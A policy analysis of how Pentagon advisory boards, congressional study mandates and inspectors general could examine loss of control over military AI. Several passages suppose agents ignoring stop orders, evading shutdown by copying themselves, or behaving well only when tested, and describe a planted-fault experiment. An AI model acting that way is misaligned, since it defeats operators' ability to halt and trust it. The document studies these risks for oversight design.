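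The Naval Research Advisory Committee is the most instructive of the four boards because Congress authorised it by statute, in 1946. GAO described its mission as becoming familiar with the Navy's problems, keeping up with research on them and judging whether the Navy was doing enough. In practice, a group of senior Navy officials identified the committee's assignments and an assistant secretary approved them, although a member could reasonably have read the mission as permission to investigate any neglected problem. A broad mission in law was therefore not enough to give members control of their agenda. If Congress wants advisers to choose their own questions about AI, it should explicitly permit them to do so.

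### What one extra sentence does

Congress has authorized members of the Reserve Forces Policy Board, which advises the secretary of defense on the National Guard and the other reserve forces, to raise topics for the board themselves. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which contains most military law, the board may act on whatever its chair refers to it and on "any matter" raised by the secretary of defense or by a board member, who doesn't need a sponsor's signature.

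The board's advice has to concern the capabilities, efficiency and effectiveness of the reserves. It could study an AI system that the reserves use, but not whether a commercial laboratory might lose control of its newest model. For example, a National Guard unit might have an AI agent that orders spare parts and has begun placing orders nobody approved. A board member might then want to know whether the unit can still switch it off.

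An ordinary Pentagon board needs terms of reference before it can start work. The defense secretary's 2021 memo, *DoD Advisory Committees*, required them for all committee work "unless otherwise provided for by statute or Presidential directive". The sentence in Title 10 appears to qualify for that exception. The Air Force board's charter contained the same exception, so a similar sentence from Congress would presumably have freed that board from the requirement too.

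She and a colleague could then start reading and drafting. The 2007 instruction did not count a gathering of a few members as a committee meeting if they met only to collect information, do research or write a paper for the full board. They would also have some staff help, which members of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board would lack if they chose their own question. Title 10 gives the Reserve Forces Policy Board a full-time officer from each of six reserve components, and requires those officers to do their staff work "in an independent manner". But they also act as liaisons to their own components, and an ambitious colonel might be reluctant to ask his own service why it can't stop its software.

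Her claim to the agent's logs is weaker, because Title 10 gives the board no right to information. But the 2007 instruction required every part of the department to give a committee the information "necessary for the performance of its functions", as far as the law allowed. This board's functions include acting on matters that a member raises, so the duty should cover her question, whereas for a board that may only answer assigned questions it arguably covers only those. A lawyer for the unit might reject this reading, and the department can rewrite the instruction whenever it likes.

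Whether the statute also gives the board control of its agenda is harder to settle. FACA applies to a committee created by statute except where that statute "specifically provides otherwise", and Title 10 does not mention agendas here. The federal officer therefore probably keeps the power to delay her by keeping a matter off the agenda. One could argue that Congress must have meant to override the officer, because a right to act on any matter is worthless if the officer can block it this way. But the exception requires a specific provision, and the sentence in Title 10 may only describe what the board may consider once it is properly in session. Using the power against a right that Congress had written down would at least be awkward, and the instruction forbade federal employees to interfere with a committee's daily functions.

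If the board adopts her paper, it goes to the secretary of defense. Title 10 does not require him to answer it, publish it or send it to Congress. He also appoints the board's chair and can fill ten of its other seats with outsiders, government employees or serving officers. Members who work for him may hesitate to raise something he does not want to hear.

The next section of Title 10 gives members less choice but makes their advice harder for officials to avoid. The Army Reserve Forces Policy Committee, a group of 15 officers, must review and comment on major policy matters that directly affect the Army's reserves, whether or not anyone requests it. Its comments "shall accompany the final report" on any such matter when the report goes to the Army secretary and the chief of staff.

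The same rule could apply to AI. Before a service put an agent on an operational network, a technical committee would have to comment on whether the operators could stop it, and the comment would accompany the request for approval. The rule would work well for planned decisions, but less well for an agent that began to ignore instructions after a year in use, because no new decision would trigger a review. A member's right to raise any matter is better suited to that case.

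| Body | Who can start a study? | Right to information | What must officials do with the advice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, Technology and Innovation Board (2026 charter) | The secretary of war, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research, in writing | None in the charter | They "may act" on it |
| Air Force Scientific Advisory Board (2022 charter) | The Air Force secretary chooses topics; that secretary or Pentagon leaders approve written terms | None in the charter | They "may act" on it |
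| Reserve Forces Policy Board (statute) | The chair, any member or the secretary of defense | None in the statute | Nothing |
| Army Reserve Forces Policy Committee (statute) | It must comment on major policy matters affecting the Army's reserves, with no request needed | None in the clause on its duties | They must attach its comments to the final report |

It is hard to tell how often members of the Reserve Forces Policy Board have used their right to raise matters. The statute doesn't require the board to record who first raised a matter, so a list of its recommendations wouldn't show this. Any minutes that aren't secret might, because FACA requires every committee to keep detailed minutes of the matters it discussed.

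A secretary appears to have acted on the board's advice at least once. The Reserve Forces Policy Board says it recommended in fiscal 2023 that the secretary issue a new policy on combining active and reserve forces, and that Secretary Lloyd Austin did so in the autumn of 2024. The board's own account doesn't show whether Austin had asked for the idea or would have issued the policy anyway. A recommendation to coordinate the forces better is also much easier to accept than a warning that the department can't control something it has bought.

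Letting members choose the question also gives their private interests more room. GAO examined the financial statements of 117 members of military science panels and found that 32 worked for, or had a financial interest in, organisations with contracts that the panels' advice might affect. GAO didn't establish that any of them had slanted the advice. Such an interest can distort the answer even when a sponsor assigns the question, but if members choose it, someone with shares in an AI company could also steer the board towards a rival's failures or away from AI entirely. People who know the newest AI systems well have often worked for the companies that make them, so a board on loss of control could not easily avoid the problem by excluding them. It could instead require members to disclose their interests before they vote on a topic as well as before they study it.

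### How two secretaries emptied the boards

In early 2021, soon after taking office, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin suspended all the Pentagon's advisory committees. His memo listed more than 40 of them and ordered a "zero-based review", in which each sponsor had to make the case for keeping its committees. He ended most members' service by 16 February. The sponsor of the Reserve Forces Policy Board had until 26 February to make its case, ten days after nearly all the board's members were due to leave.

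Title 10 didn't prevent this. The section that provides for the board and its 20 seats sets no term length, no rule on dismissal and no deadline for filling a vacancy. The secretary of defense fills every seat except the Coast Guard's, which the secretary of homeland security fills. The memo allowed only the Coast Guard member to stay.

The statute did protect the board's existence. Austin's officials could recommend closing a committee that the department had created. For committees that Congress had created, the memo referred to possible changes to the law, which only Congress could make. The same difference mattered later, when the War Department merged two boards into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board and announced the change as a break with "indecisive overlapping groups". Secretary Hegseth could combine the old boards on his own authority because no statute required either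 of them.

Statutory protection was of little use to the Reserve Forces Policy Board while it couldn't meet. Austin allowed the board to resume on 29 November 2021 but did not name its new members until 9 June 2022, according to HSToday's *DOD Announces New Reserve Forces Policy Board Members*. By then, almost 16 months had passed since the deadline for the old members to leave. The Air Force's scientific board, which had no statute of its own, waited 13 months to restart, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Forces Scientific Advisory Board Welcomes New Chair in Nilis Sandell*. The two delays aren't exactly comparable, but there is no sign that a statute got a board back to work sooner.

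Exemption from FACA didn't protect committees from Austin's suspension either. The suspension expressly covered exempt committees, including the National Security Agency's Emerging Technologies Board. By statute the agency's director appoints that board's members, but the director is subordinate to the secretary, and the memo ended the members' service too. So even if an agency frees a cleared body from holding public meetings and having its agendas approved, one memo from the secretary can still remove all its members.

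Hegseth dismissed the Defense Department's advisory bodies on 23 April 2025. *Defense Policy Board renewed* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that he wanted "fresh thinking". The department's statement, quoted in *Hegseth dismisses Pentagon advisory committees* (Druker, 2025), also mentioned a new strategic direction and the efficient use of resources. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* describes a "tit-for-tat" that began in late 2020, when President Trump replaced many advisers with people closer to him, whom Austin then removed.

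The department brought some boards back faster than others. By August 2025 it was re-establishing the Defense Policy Board, which it had created for itself. It renewed the Air Force's scientific board in 2026, and the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force appoints 14 members to Scientific Advisory Board* announced new members whom the Air Force secretary had nominated and the secretary of war had approved. The Reserve Forces Policy Board, the one whose members may choose their own questions, was still "in the process of reconstituting," according to a notice on its website. The notice gave 2026 as the expected year for resuming work but no date for the next meeting.

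Neither secretary's stated reasons involved an unwelcome report. This makes the episodes more worrying for a body that might study loss of control, because its work could end even if nobody objected to its warnings. A new secretary can clear out every board at once, for political reasons or simply to tidy up, and this would end the study of AI along with advice on unrelated subjects such as military cemeteries. A secretary who disliked a particular board's work could also use a general clear-out to end it without saying so.

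Most of the members Austin kept in 2021 had been appointed by someone else. They included the visitors of the Air Force Academy, appointed by the president and Congress, and the members of the National Security Education Board, whose membership the president and the statute determine. He also kept the members of two boards of actuaries, though he did appoint them. He had suspended the operations of all these committees, but a board that still has its members can start work the day the suspension ends, without waiting for the secretary to choose new ones.

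## Can Congress order the study instead?

Congress can order a study of loss of control over AI whether or not the Pentagon wants one. It came close with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which required the Pentagon to work out how people would oversee and override very advanced AI, and to report by 31 January 2027. But Congress gave the work to the Pentagon's own leaders, with no extra staff or money. Two proposals from 2026 deal more directly with deceptive and autonomous AI, but would also leave the Pentagon in charge.

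### How Congress turns a question into a study

Congress directs a study through a few lines in a bill or in the report that a committee publishes to explain the bill. Once the bill becomes law, the agency must by law carry out a study ordered in its text. Report language only records what the committee wants. An agency may legally disregard it, but that is rarely wise, since the same committee will write another bill next year.

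The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, a document of this kind, recommends about $1.07 trillion for defence. Officials who hope to spend some of that money have good reason to treat the committee's requests as orders. In 2026, when Senate appropriators called for more insight into the Army's aviation plans, a senior Army official said the service would deliver "multi-year program plans", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

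Members of Congress who want a study of an awkward subject may find report language easier to get than a statute, because one committee can issue it without persuading the other chamber or the president. Report language would probably be enough for a sponsor who hadn't thought of the question, but an unwilling sponsor could submit a cursory study and do nothing more unless someone complained.

The wording also affects who does the work. If Congress tells the secretary of defense to study something without specifying who should do it, he can generally choose among his own staff, a contractor and an advisory board. Congress can remove that choice by naming the body, as it did in the fiscal 2025 NDAA.

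Section 245 of that law required the Defense Science Board to study whether the Ronald Reagan Ballistic Missile Defense Test Site and the Army garrison on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, should join the Major Range and Test Facility Base, a core group of test sites that the department maintains. The board's *Current Studies* page lists the areas of focus, including the reasons for the split funding, the effect of the garrison's condition on testing, and the atoll's role in future missions.

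This is a good question because it concerns a particular place and its answer leads to a decision. No under secretary had to propose it, though the Pentagon kept some influence through the study's terms of reference.

Congress's order also survived the merger that ended the Defense Science Board in January 2026. The board's successor listed the Kwajalein study among its current work at the end of that month. If the members had chosen the subject themselves, the successor would have had no obligation to continue the study. However, the study was still unfinished more than a year after the law passed, and a delay that long would matter more for a study of AI, which changes faster than Kwajalein.

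Congress can also send a question to a body outside the Pentagon. The fiscal 2025 law called for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study munitions stocks. By November 2026, GAO had concluded that the Pentagon needed an overarching plan for munitions, Defense Daily reported. GAO reports to Congress, so unwelcome findings do not have to go through an under secretary before they reach lawmakers. This makes GAO an obvious choice for a question the Pentagon would rather not ask, although the munitions report came out nearly two years after Congress ordered it.

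Congress could write an AI version of section 245. It could require the Science, Technology and Innovation Board to assess whether operators can stop the AI agents on the department's networks, order the commands to hand over their logs, and have the report sent to the armed services committees on the day the secretary receives it. The board would then not need the under secretary's goodwill to take up the question, demand the logs or get its report to Congress. It might still need extra money for tests.

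### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress ordered something much broader for fiscal 2026. Section 1535 of that year's NDAA required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee's main subject is advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the committee's duties. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks. It must forecast how the technology will develop, including AI agents, and analyse what would happen if the department built such systems into its networks. It must also study adversaries' progress towards AGI and find ways to counter the threats.

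Some of the wording comes close to describing loss of control. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) quotes a requirement to assess how AI could affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". The committee must also identify guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical". The quoted passages do not contain the phrase "loss of control", which is Apollo's own description of the danger.

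The missing phrase probably matters less than what the duties cover. An agent that keeps working after a commander orders it to stop is plainly an override problem. The duty to consider oversight of missions would also cover officers who approve whatever an AI system recommends because they no longer have time to check it. Senior officials may be better placed than physicists to examine this passive loss of control, since they decide how much time the officers have. The duties less clearly require the committee to consider what would happen if a commercial system escaped its developer, because most of the committee's work concerns the department's own use of AI and the threat from adversaries.

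The committee's lack of independence is a bigger weakness. Its chairs are the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its members come mainly from the senior ranks of the services and the offices responsible for technology. They can get almost any Pentagon document, but they are also responsible for putting AI into use, so a finding that the Pentagon could not reliably stop its AI agents would reflect badly on their own decisions.

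The committee's members also have little time. Congress required only quarterly meetings, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee might meet just three or four times before the report is due. Since it has no dedicated staff or budget, they expect its members may be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who could satisfy Congress's instructions while putting off the harder disagreements.

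The deputy secretary could get help without a new law. He could ask the Science, Technology and Innovation Board to test whether people can override a few of the department's agents, then bring the results to the steering committee. He could also pay JASON for a study under section 222. If the committee's co-chair wanted it, either option would give the committee evidence from people who do not run the programmes.

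As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee existed or had met. They warn against reading too much into this, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. Senator Jim Banks had noticed the deadline, and in March he asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days, though he suggested a focus on competition with China.

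The committee is due to last until 31 December 2027, eleven months after its report, with no further document to produce. It could use that time to put its policy into practice, or do nothing. For most of 2027 it could also examine a new problem with AI without asking Congress for a new assignment, a freedom the Pentagon's advisory boards lack.

### The systems that Congress told the Pentagon to assess

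Section 1533 of the same law comes closer to ordering an inspection. It requires a team of Pentagon technology officials to develop a standard way of assessing the department's AI models and to set rules for testing and approving them. The Pentagon had to form the team by 1 June 2026, and the team must finish the assessment framework by June 2027. The Pentagon then has until 1 January 2028, two years after Congress passed the law, to assess its major AI systems.

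A "major" system is one that at least 500 people in the department use in a year, excluding systems still in research or testing. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, would easily qualify if the team treated it as one system, since up to 2 million people use it each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and the law leaves unclear whether the new standards will apply to them. For example, an agent that forty people use for cyber operations would not qualify as major.

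The number of users is a poor guide to which systems to inspect for loss-of-control risk. A writing assistant with half a million users may only be able to produce text, while an agent with forty users may hold passwords to other machines. It would make more sense to start with the systems that can act on their own and are hardest to switch off.

### What was on the table in December 2026

Congress often puts such orders in the yearly defence bill because it nearly always passes. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved its version in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the full House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version (*Important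 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

The final text had not appeared by the start of December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that people familiar with the talks expected it within days. Until it appeared, outsiders could not be sure which AI provisions the negotiators had kept.

Both chambers' versions included rules on autonomous weapons. The House version would direct the Pentagon to set procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. Those procedures would establish who was responsible if a weapon kept firing, but not whether that person could have stopped it.

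Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a more ambitious plan in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon, led by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The initiative would review AI companies' safety policies alongside classified documents and run exercises on possible crises. It would then write response plans, including how the department would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing centres.

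Under Harrigan's text, the department would define levels of AGI with attention to "model autonomy" and "strategic deception", both of which could make a system harder to control. The text does not use the phrase "loss of control", and the closest phrase is "control challenges", a topic in a course for generals, admirals and senior civilian officials. Much of the rest is about China, including a permanent group of analysts to track its progress and a classified programme to counter its military AI.

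One useful provision of the amendment would require the officer in charge to give policy recommendations to the secretary of defense, the president and Congress, so the initiative could warn lawmakers about a danger they had never asked about. Few advisory boards have the kind of staff the amendment would require. At least half the initiative's technical staff would need graduate-level training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and the department would have to set standards for expertise in AI safety.

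But the same officer is responsible for getting AI into military use. The amendment would also have him assess whether the Pentagon should run its own project to build AGI. Staff who concluded that advanced agents were too hard to stop would be reporting an unwelcome finding to the office that distributes them, and perhaps to one that hoped to build a larger system. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital official, had already rejected calls for an AI slowdown.

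Senator Kirsten Gillibrand took a different approach with S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. She introduced it as a separate bill on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill does not order a study or mention loss of control by name, but it would require AI companies with Pentagon contracts to report some of the behaviour that might lead to it.

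A company would have 72 hours to report an attempt by a model, acting on its own, to copy out its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. It would have a week to report deceptive behaviour or "unauthorized autonomous action" that posed a significant risk, and the secretary would then have another week to notify the armed services committees. Congress could therefore learn about an agent's unauthorized action within about two weeks of the developer finding out.

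The bill has some gaps. The reporting duty applies to companies that supply "frontier" models, and the secretary decides which models qualify. A company need not report worrying behaviour that it has already disclosed to the department, so a known fault that became more frequent might go unreported. The first reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering, although he would have no power to keep the news from Congress.

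Gillibrand's bill would also make the Pentagon check certain systems before using them, including autonomous weapons and AI that helps choose targets. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that operators had clear procedures for shutting the system down, and the person accountable for it would need the "practical ability" to do so. A study of loss of control would address a similar question, but under the bill the Pentagon would be assessing its own systems.

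| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it covers that bears on control | Who does the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1535, fiscal 2026 NDAA | In force | Human oversight and the ability to override AI | Senior Pentagon and military leaders |
| Section 1533, fiscal 2026 NDAA | In force | Testing and approval of AI models | Pentagon technology officials |
| AGI Preparedness Initiative | Offered in June as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA; final bill not yet released | Model autonomy, strategic deception and planning for crises | The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer |
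| S. 4656 | Introduced in June as a separate bill | Deception, unauthorised action, attempts to copy out weights and the ability to shut systems down | AI contractors report incidents; Pentagon officials approve systems |

### Why an order may not be enough

Congress can order a study only if someone there thinks of the question. That was fairly easy with Kwajalein, because Congress could inspect the site and its funding. With AI, the most important fact may be in a company's test results or on a classified network, and the people who know about it may not realise that Congress would care. Incident reports of the kind Gillibrand proposes could help, because a committee that learned of a model hiding its mistakes could order a study of that behaviour. A cleared panel that could choose its own questions might still notice a problem before it became an incident.

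Congress also has trouble deciding which of its members should ask for a study. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about whether to create a special committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had declined to rule one out in October. Some incoming committee leaders were then reported to be lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. A special committee would make one group in Congress responsible for the subject. Without one, members of the armed services committees could ask about military agents while nobody asked what would happen if a commercial system spread to military and civilian networks at once.

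Even a well-written order may not survive the final negotiations. Eastland notes that the White House and other parts of the administration typically lobby for changes while the House and Senate reconcile their bills. The previous year, a campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got a measure on AI chips removed from the defence bill. An agency that wanted to avoid a study of loss of control could also lobby to have it removed, and might not need to argue its case publicly, since no industry stands to profit from the study. But it would have to persuade the negotiators, which is harder than leaving a board's terms of reference unsigned.

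The yearly calendar also causes delays. The House committee finished its bill the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lawmakers could still add a study at a later stage, but if they did so in the final bill in December and allowed a year for it, the results would arrive about seventeen months after the attack. By then the Pentagon might be using very different agents from the ones that caused the concern. The Super Intelligence Force has a 120-day deadline and should be quicker, but its findings will go to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

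Congress can avoid some of this delay by setting a 90-day deadline, and a committee chair can ask for a briefing without waiting for a bill. But testing takes time, and Basumallik and colleagues acknowledge that Congress sometimes demands work faster than agencies can do it. Congress could instead ask for an early briefing on the testers' findings and a full report later. The team under section 1533 already has to brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching each major milestone, but Congress put no such requirement on the AI Futures Steering Committee.

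Without that pressure, the steering committee could meet its deadline and achieve very little. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such a committee can turn into a "box-checking exercise" unless its leaders put their own time into it. For example, it might write that commanders will retain appropriate oversight of AI without having anyone try to switch an agent off. That report would cover the required subject, and a busy congressional office might file it without noticing that nobody had run the test.

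The report is due in the new Congress's first month, when many committees will have new leaders looking for subjects to investigate. These leaders could ask which agents the Pentagon tested, who gave the order to stop, and how long each agent kept running afterwards. If they got no answers, they could assign the next study to GAO or an advisory board and specify the tests in the law.

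## Would an inspector general's independence suit scientific advice?

An inspector general's powers would suit a body that checks how the government runs its own AI systems, but they are less suited to judging what future systems might do. An inspector general is an official inside an agency who has legal power to start audits and investigations and must report to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general could open an inquiry into AI agents without an order from anyone, even if no congressional committee had thought to ask for one. The weak point is job security. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and 16 others in January 2025, and a judge who found that he had broken the law refused to reinstate the eight who sued.

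### Powers that advisory boards lack

The U.S. Code lets the Pentagon inspector general start any audit or investigation in the department that he or she "considers appropriate". The inspector general can therefore trace a faulty AI agent through any part of the department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force. Members of the Reserve Forces Policy Board can also choose their own questions, but only about the reserves.

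The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena witnesses, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena if they refuse to appear. Advisory boards have no such power. If an AI agent kept running after its operators told it to stop, the inspector general could subpoena an engineer at the company that built it. She has to use other methods to question federal employees, so the subpoena is mainly useful for outsiders. She must notify the attorney general seven days before issuing one, and the testimony has to be necessary for her work, which concerns the department. She probably couldn't use a subpoena to investigate a commercial model that the Pentagon had never used.

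She also has a stronger claim to documents. Congress wrote a special clause letting the secretary of defense keep certain secrets from the inspector general, which implies that she can normally expect to see the rest. If a unit's lawyer argues that she has no right to the agent's logs, her own general counsel can answer him. That counsel works only for her and so doesn't need to consider what the secretary would prefer. The inspector general also can't be a member of the armed forces, so her next promotion doesn't depend on the service she is investigating.

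People inside the department can bring problems to the inspector general. The U.S. Code forbids officials to punish an employee for such a complaint, unless the employee knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. Members of the armed forces count as employees for this purpose. A sergeant who sees an AI agent ordering parts after a stop command could report it and wouldn't need to find out which advisory board covers AI, or whether that board will meet soon.

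The Pentagon inspector general's findings reach Congress through the secretary of defense, who must forward her twice-yearly reports to several committees. When she reports an especially serious problem, he has seven days to forward the report. He must do so even if he disagrees with it, whereas he could legally withhold the advice that most of the Pentagon's boards give him.

Congress has also made it harder to underfund an inspector general without anyone noticing, at least in the intelligence agencies. Their shared inspector general sends a yearly budget request to the Director of National Intelligence. The director must include the amounts in the president's budget and share them with the relevant committees, according to PolicyRisk's *War and National Defense*, an unofficial copy of the statute with a summary. This doesn't guarantee the money, but Congress can see what the inspector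 general asked for.

### When the secretary can stop the work

Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense can block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general if it needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, other units' criminal investigations related to national security, or any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The provision still had this wording in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*.

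A study of loss of control could easily require information from that list. For example, a study of an agent that helps plan cyber operations would probably involve both operational plans and intelligence. In such an inquiry, the inspector general works under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control", so the secretary can direct the work. The secretary can also stop it, but only after deciding that this is necessary to preserve the national security interests of the United States. Alternatively, the secretary can let the inquiry continue but deny the inspector general access to the information.

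But the secretary can't block an inspector general's work without Congress hearing about it. Suppose the inspector general decides to test whether forty operators can stop their cyber agent, and the secretary forbids the test on 1 March. The inspector general must tell the armed services committees and other committees by 31 March. The secretary then has 30 days from that statement to send them his reasons, so they should have both documents by the end of April. The committees still wouldn't know whether the agent could be dangerous, but they would know that the inspector general had wanted to find out. By contrast, an under secretary who never signs a board's terms of reference doesn't have to explain why to anyone.

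The requirement to notify Congress has a gap, because the secretary can prohibit an action only after the inspector general has decided to take it. If the inspector general expects a refusal and drops the idea, there is no prohibition to report. A private conversation beforehand could have the same effect, and Congress would probably never hear of it.

Rules elsewhere in government differ in what the head of an agency can block and in who has to admit it:

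| Inspector general | What can the agency's head block? | On what grounds? | Who must give notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon | Work, subpoenas and access involving the listed kinds of information | To preserve national security interests | The inspector general tells Congress within 30 days; the secretary sends reasons within 30 days of that |
| Intelligence community | Any investigation, inspection, audit or review | To protect vital national security interests | The director tells the intelligence committees within seven days |
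| Department of Energy | Access to certain nuclear secrets and intelligence | To protect national security or prevent significant harm to it | The secretary gives the inspector general written reasons within seven days; the inspector general then tells Congress |

Under the U.S. Code (2021), the Director of National Intelligence can stop any inspector general's review, whatever information it needs, if the interests at stake are "vital". Congress then hears from the director, sooner than it would under the Pentagon's rule. The Pentagon's rule is arguably safer despite the delay, because Congress first hears from the inspector general whom the secretary overruled.

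The Energy Department's rule matters because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have that department evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control events. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* summarises the secretary's power under the rule as concerning access to secrets. An inspector general could therefore begin a review of the department's AI evaluations and continue with whatever evidence remained available. That evidence might be enough to show that nobody had run a test.

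### Urgent concerns from intelligence staff

People who work for the intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. The term covers serious problems, false statements to Congress and retaliation, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*. Staff and contractors at the National Security Agency and three other defence intelligence agencies go to the Pentagon's inspector general. Most others go to the intelligence community's inspector general or, at the FBI, to the Justice Department's.

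The procedure is fast. Under the U.S. Code, anyone the inspector general has designated to receive complaints has seven days to pass one on. The intelligence community's inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*.

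Two weeks may be enough to check something that has already happened. A contractor might report that an agent copied its passwords to a second machine and continued from there after its operator shut down the first. The inspector general can ask for the logs of both machines and talk to the operator. But if the contractor worries that next year's model will learn to hide such copying, there are no logs to request. The inspector general could find her sincere and well qualified but still be unable to tell whether she was right.

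This route might still help cleared advisers. A JASON member studying a system for an intelligence agency might count as a contractor, and so might be able to report a failure the group had seen even if the sponsor ignored its study. But the member would have to see the failure first, and the right to complain doesn't include funding for experiments or a right to examine the next system.

### An audit and an experiment

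Inspectors are most convincing when they can compare what people did with a rule those people were supposed to follow. Suppose a Pentagon office requires testers to order an AI agent to stop mid-task at least twenty times, and to keep the logs, before the agent goes onto a live network. An inspector asks for the logs of ten agents. Seven sets are complete, two record fewer than twenty attempts, and one doesn't exist. The inspector needs to know very little about AI to report that the office broke its policy three times, and the office can hardly dismiss the finding as speculation.

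If all ten sets are complete and every agent stopped every time, the office has followed its policy. But a misaligned model could have produced the same logs by recognising the test and behaving well until it ended. The inspector can't use more logs of the same kind to determine whether the policy would detect such a model.

Someone would have to test the policy on models with a known fault. Researchers could train ten copies of an agent to obey stop orders in the test room and ignore them on the live network. They would mix these with ten normal copies and run all twenty on an isolated imitation of the network. The testers wouldn't know which copies were faulty. If they identified three of the ten faulty copies and flagged none of the normal ones, the policy would have missed 70% of the planted faults.

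This would be a serious finding, but much easier to dispute than a missing log, because no rule sets how many faulty copies the testers should catch. The office could object that the researchers had hidden the fault more carefully than ordinary training would, and a critic could answer that a more capable model might hide it even better. The result would also apply only to this agent and this kind of fault. Using it to predict how the policy would perform on a system that a company delivers in two years requires a judgment about how AI will change, which is common in science but not usually considered an audit finding.

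An inspector general can legally ask the harder question of whether a test finds what it is meant to find. The Pentagon's inspector general sets policy for audits of "program effectiveness" as well as of fraud and waste, and such audits could cover a test that fails to do so. The more practical problem is expertise. Under the law on the intelligence community's inspector general, as published on GovInfo, the president should choose someone with ability in accounting, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration or investigations. Those skills are useful for finding the missing logs, but designing the experiment requires different ones.

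An inspector might check compliance well and stop there. Once the section 1533 assessment framework is ready, for example, inspectors could report how many offices had followed it. A high score would look reassuring to Congress even if a misaligned model could easily pass the framework's tests.

An inspector general and a scientific panel could divide the work. The inspector general could obtain the logs and the engineers' testimony, and cleared scientists could design the experiment and explain how far its result applied to newer systems. The inspector general might even sponsor the panel because, unlike the under secretary, she has no AI programme to defend. She would have to consider the study a good use of her budget, and the secretary could still block an inquiry that depended on the listed secrets, though he would then have to give Congress his reasons.

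### Seventeen dismissals in one night

Inspectors general have more power than advisers, but in January 2025 they proved about as easy to remove. On the 24th, the White House fired 17 of them in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The 17 included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments. Shane (2025), in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*, reported that the Pentagon's was among them. The agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* recounts, so any inquiries they had under way either continued without them or stopped.

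The law had allowed the president to remove inspectors general for almost any reason, but he had to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive explanation with "detailed and case-specific reasons". He dismissed them without providing either. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and government lawyers argued that the limits on removing them were unconstitutional.

Eight of the inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Pentagon. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" the president had broken the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She still refused to reinstate them, because the president could give the proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. She held that missing those 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, as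 Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported.

Her reasoning makes sense if the 30 days are just a period of employment, but they matter more to Congress. With a month's warning, a committee could have asked the Pentagon's inspector general which inquiries were unfinished and what he expected to find, while he still had access to the files. But Congress wasn't a plaintiff, and the senators who supported the inspectors general only filed a brief. Anyone who copies the notice rule for scientific advisers should expect the same difficulty, because the advisers would be the ones in court over a rule meant to keep Congress informed.

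The emails don't show whether a particular report had annoyed anyone. An episode at the Department of Education is closer to what would worry advisers on AI. René Rocque, its acting inspector general, told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. The president later gave the job to someone else, which he was entitled to do as long as the replacement already worked in an inspector general's office. Government Executive did not report his reason.

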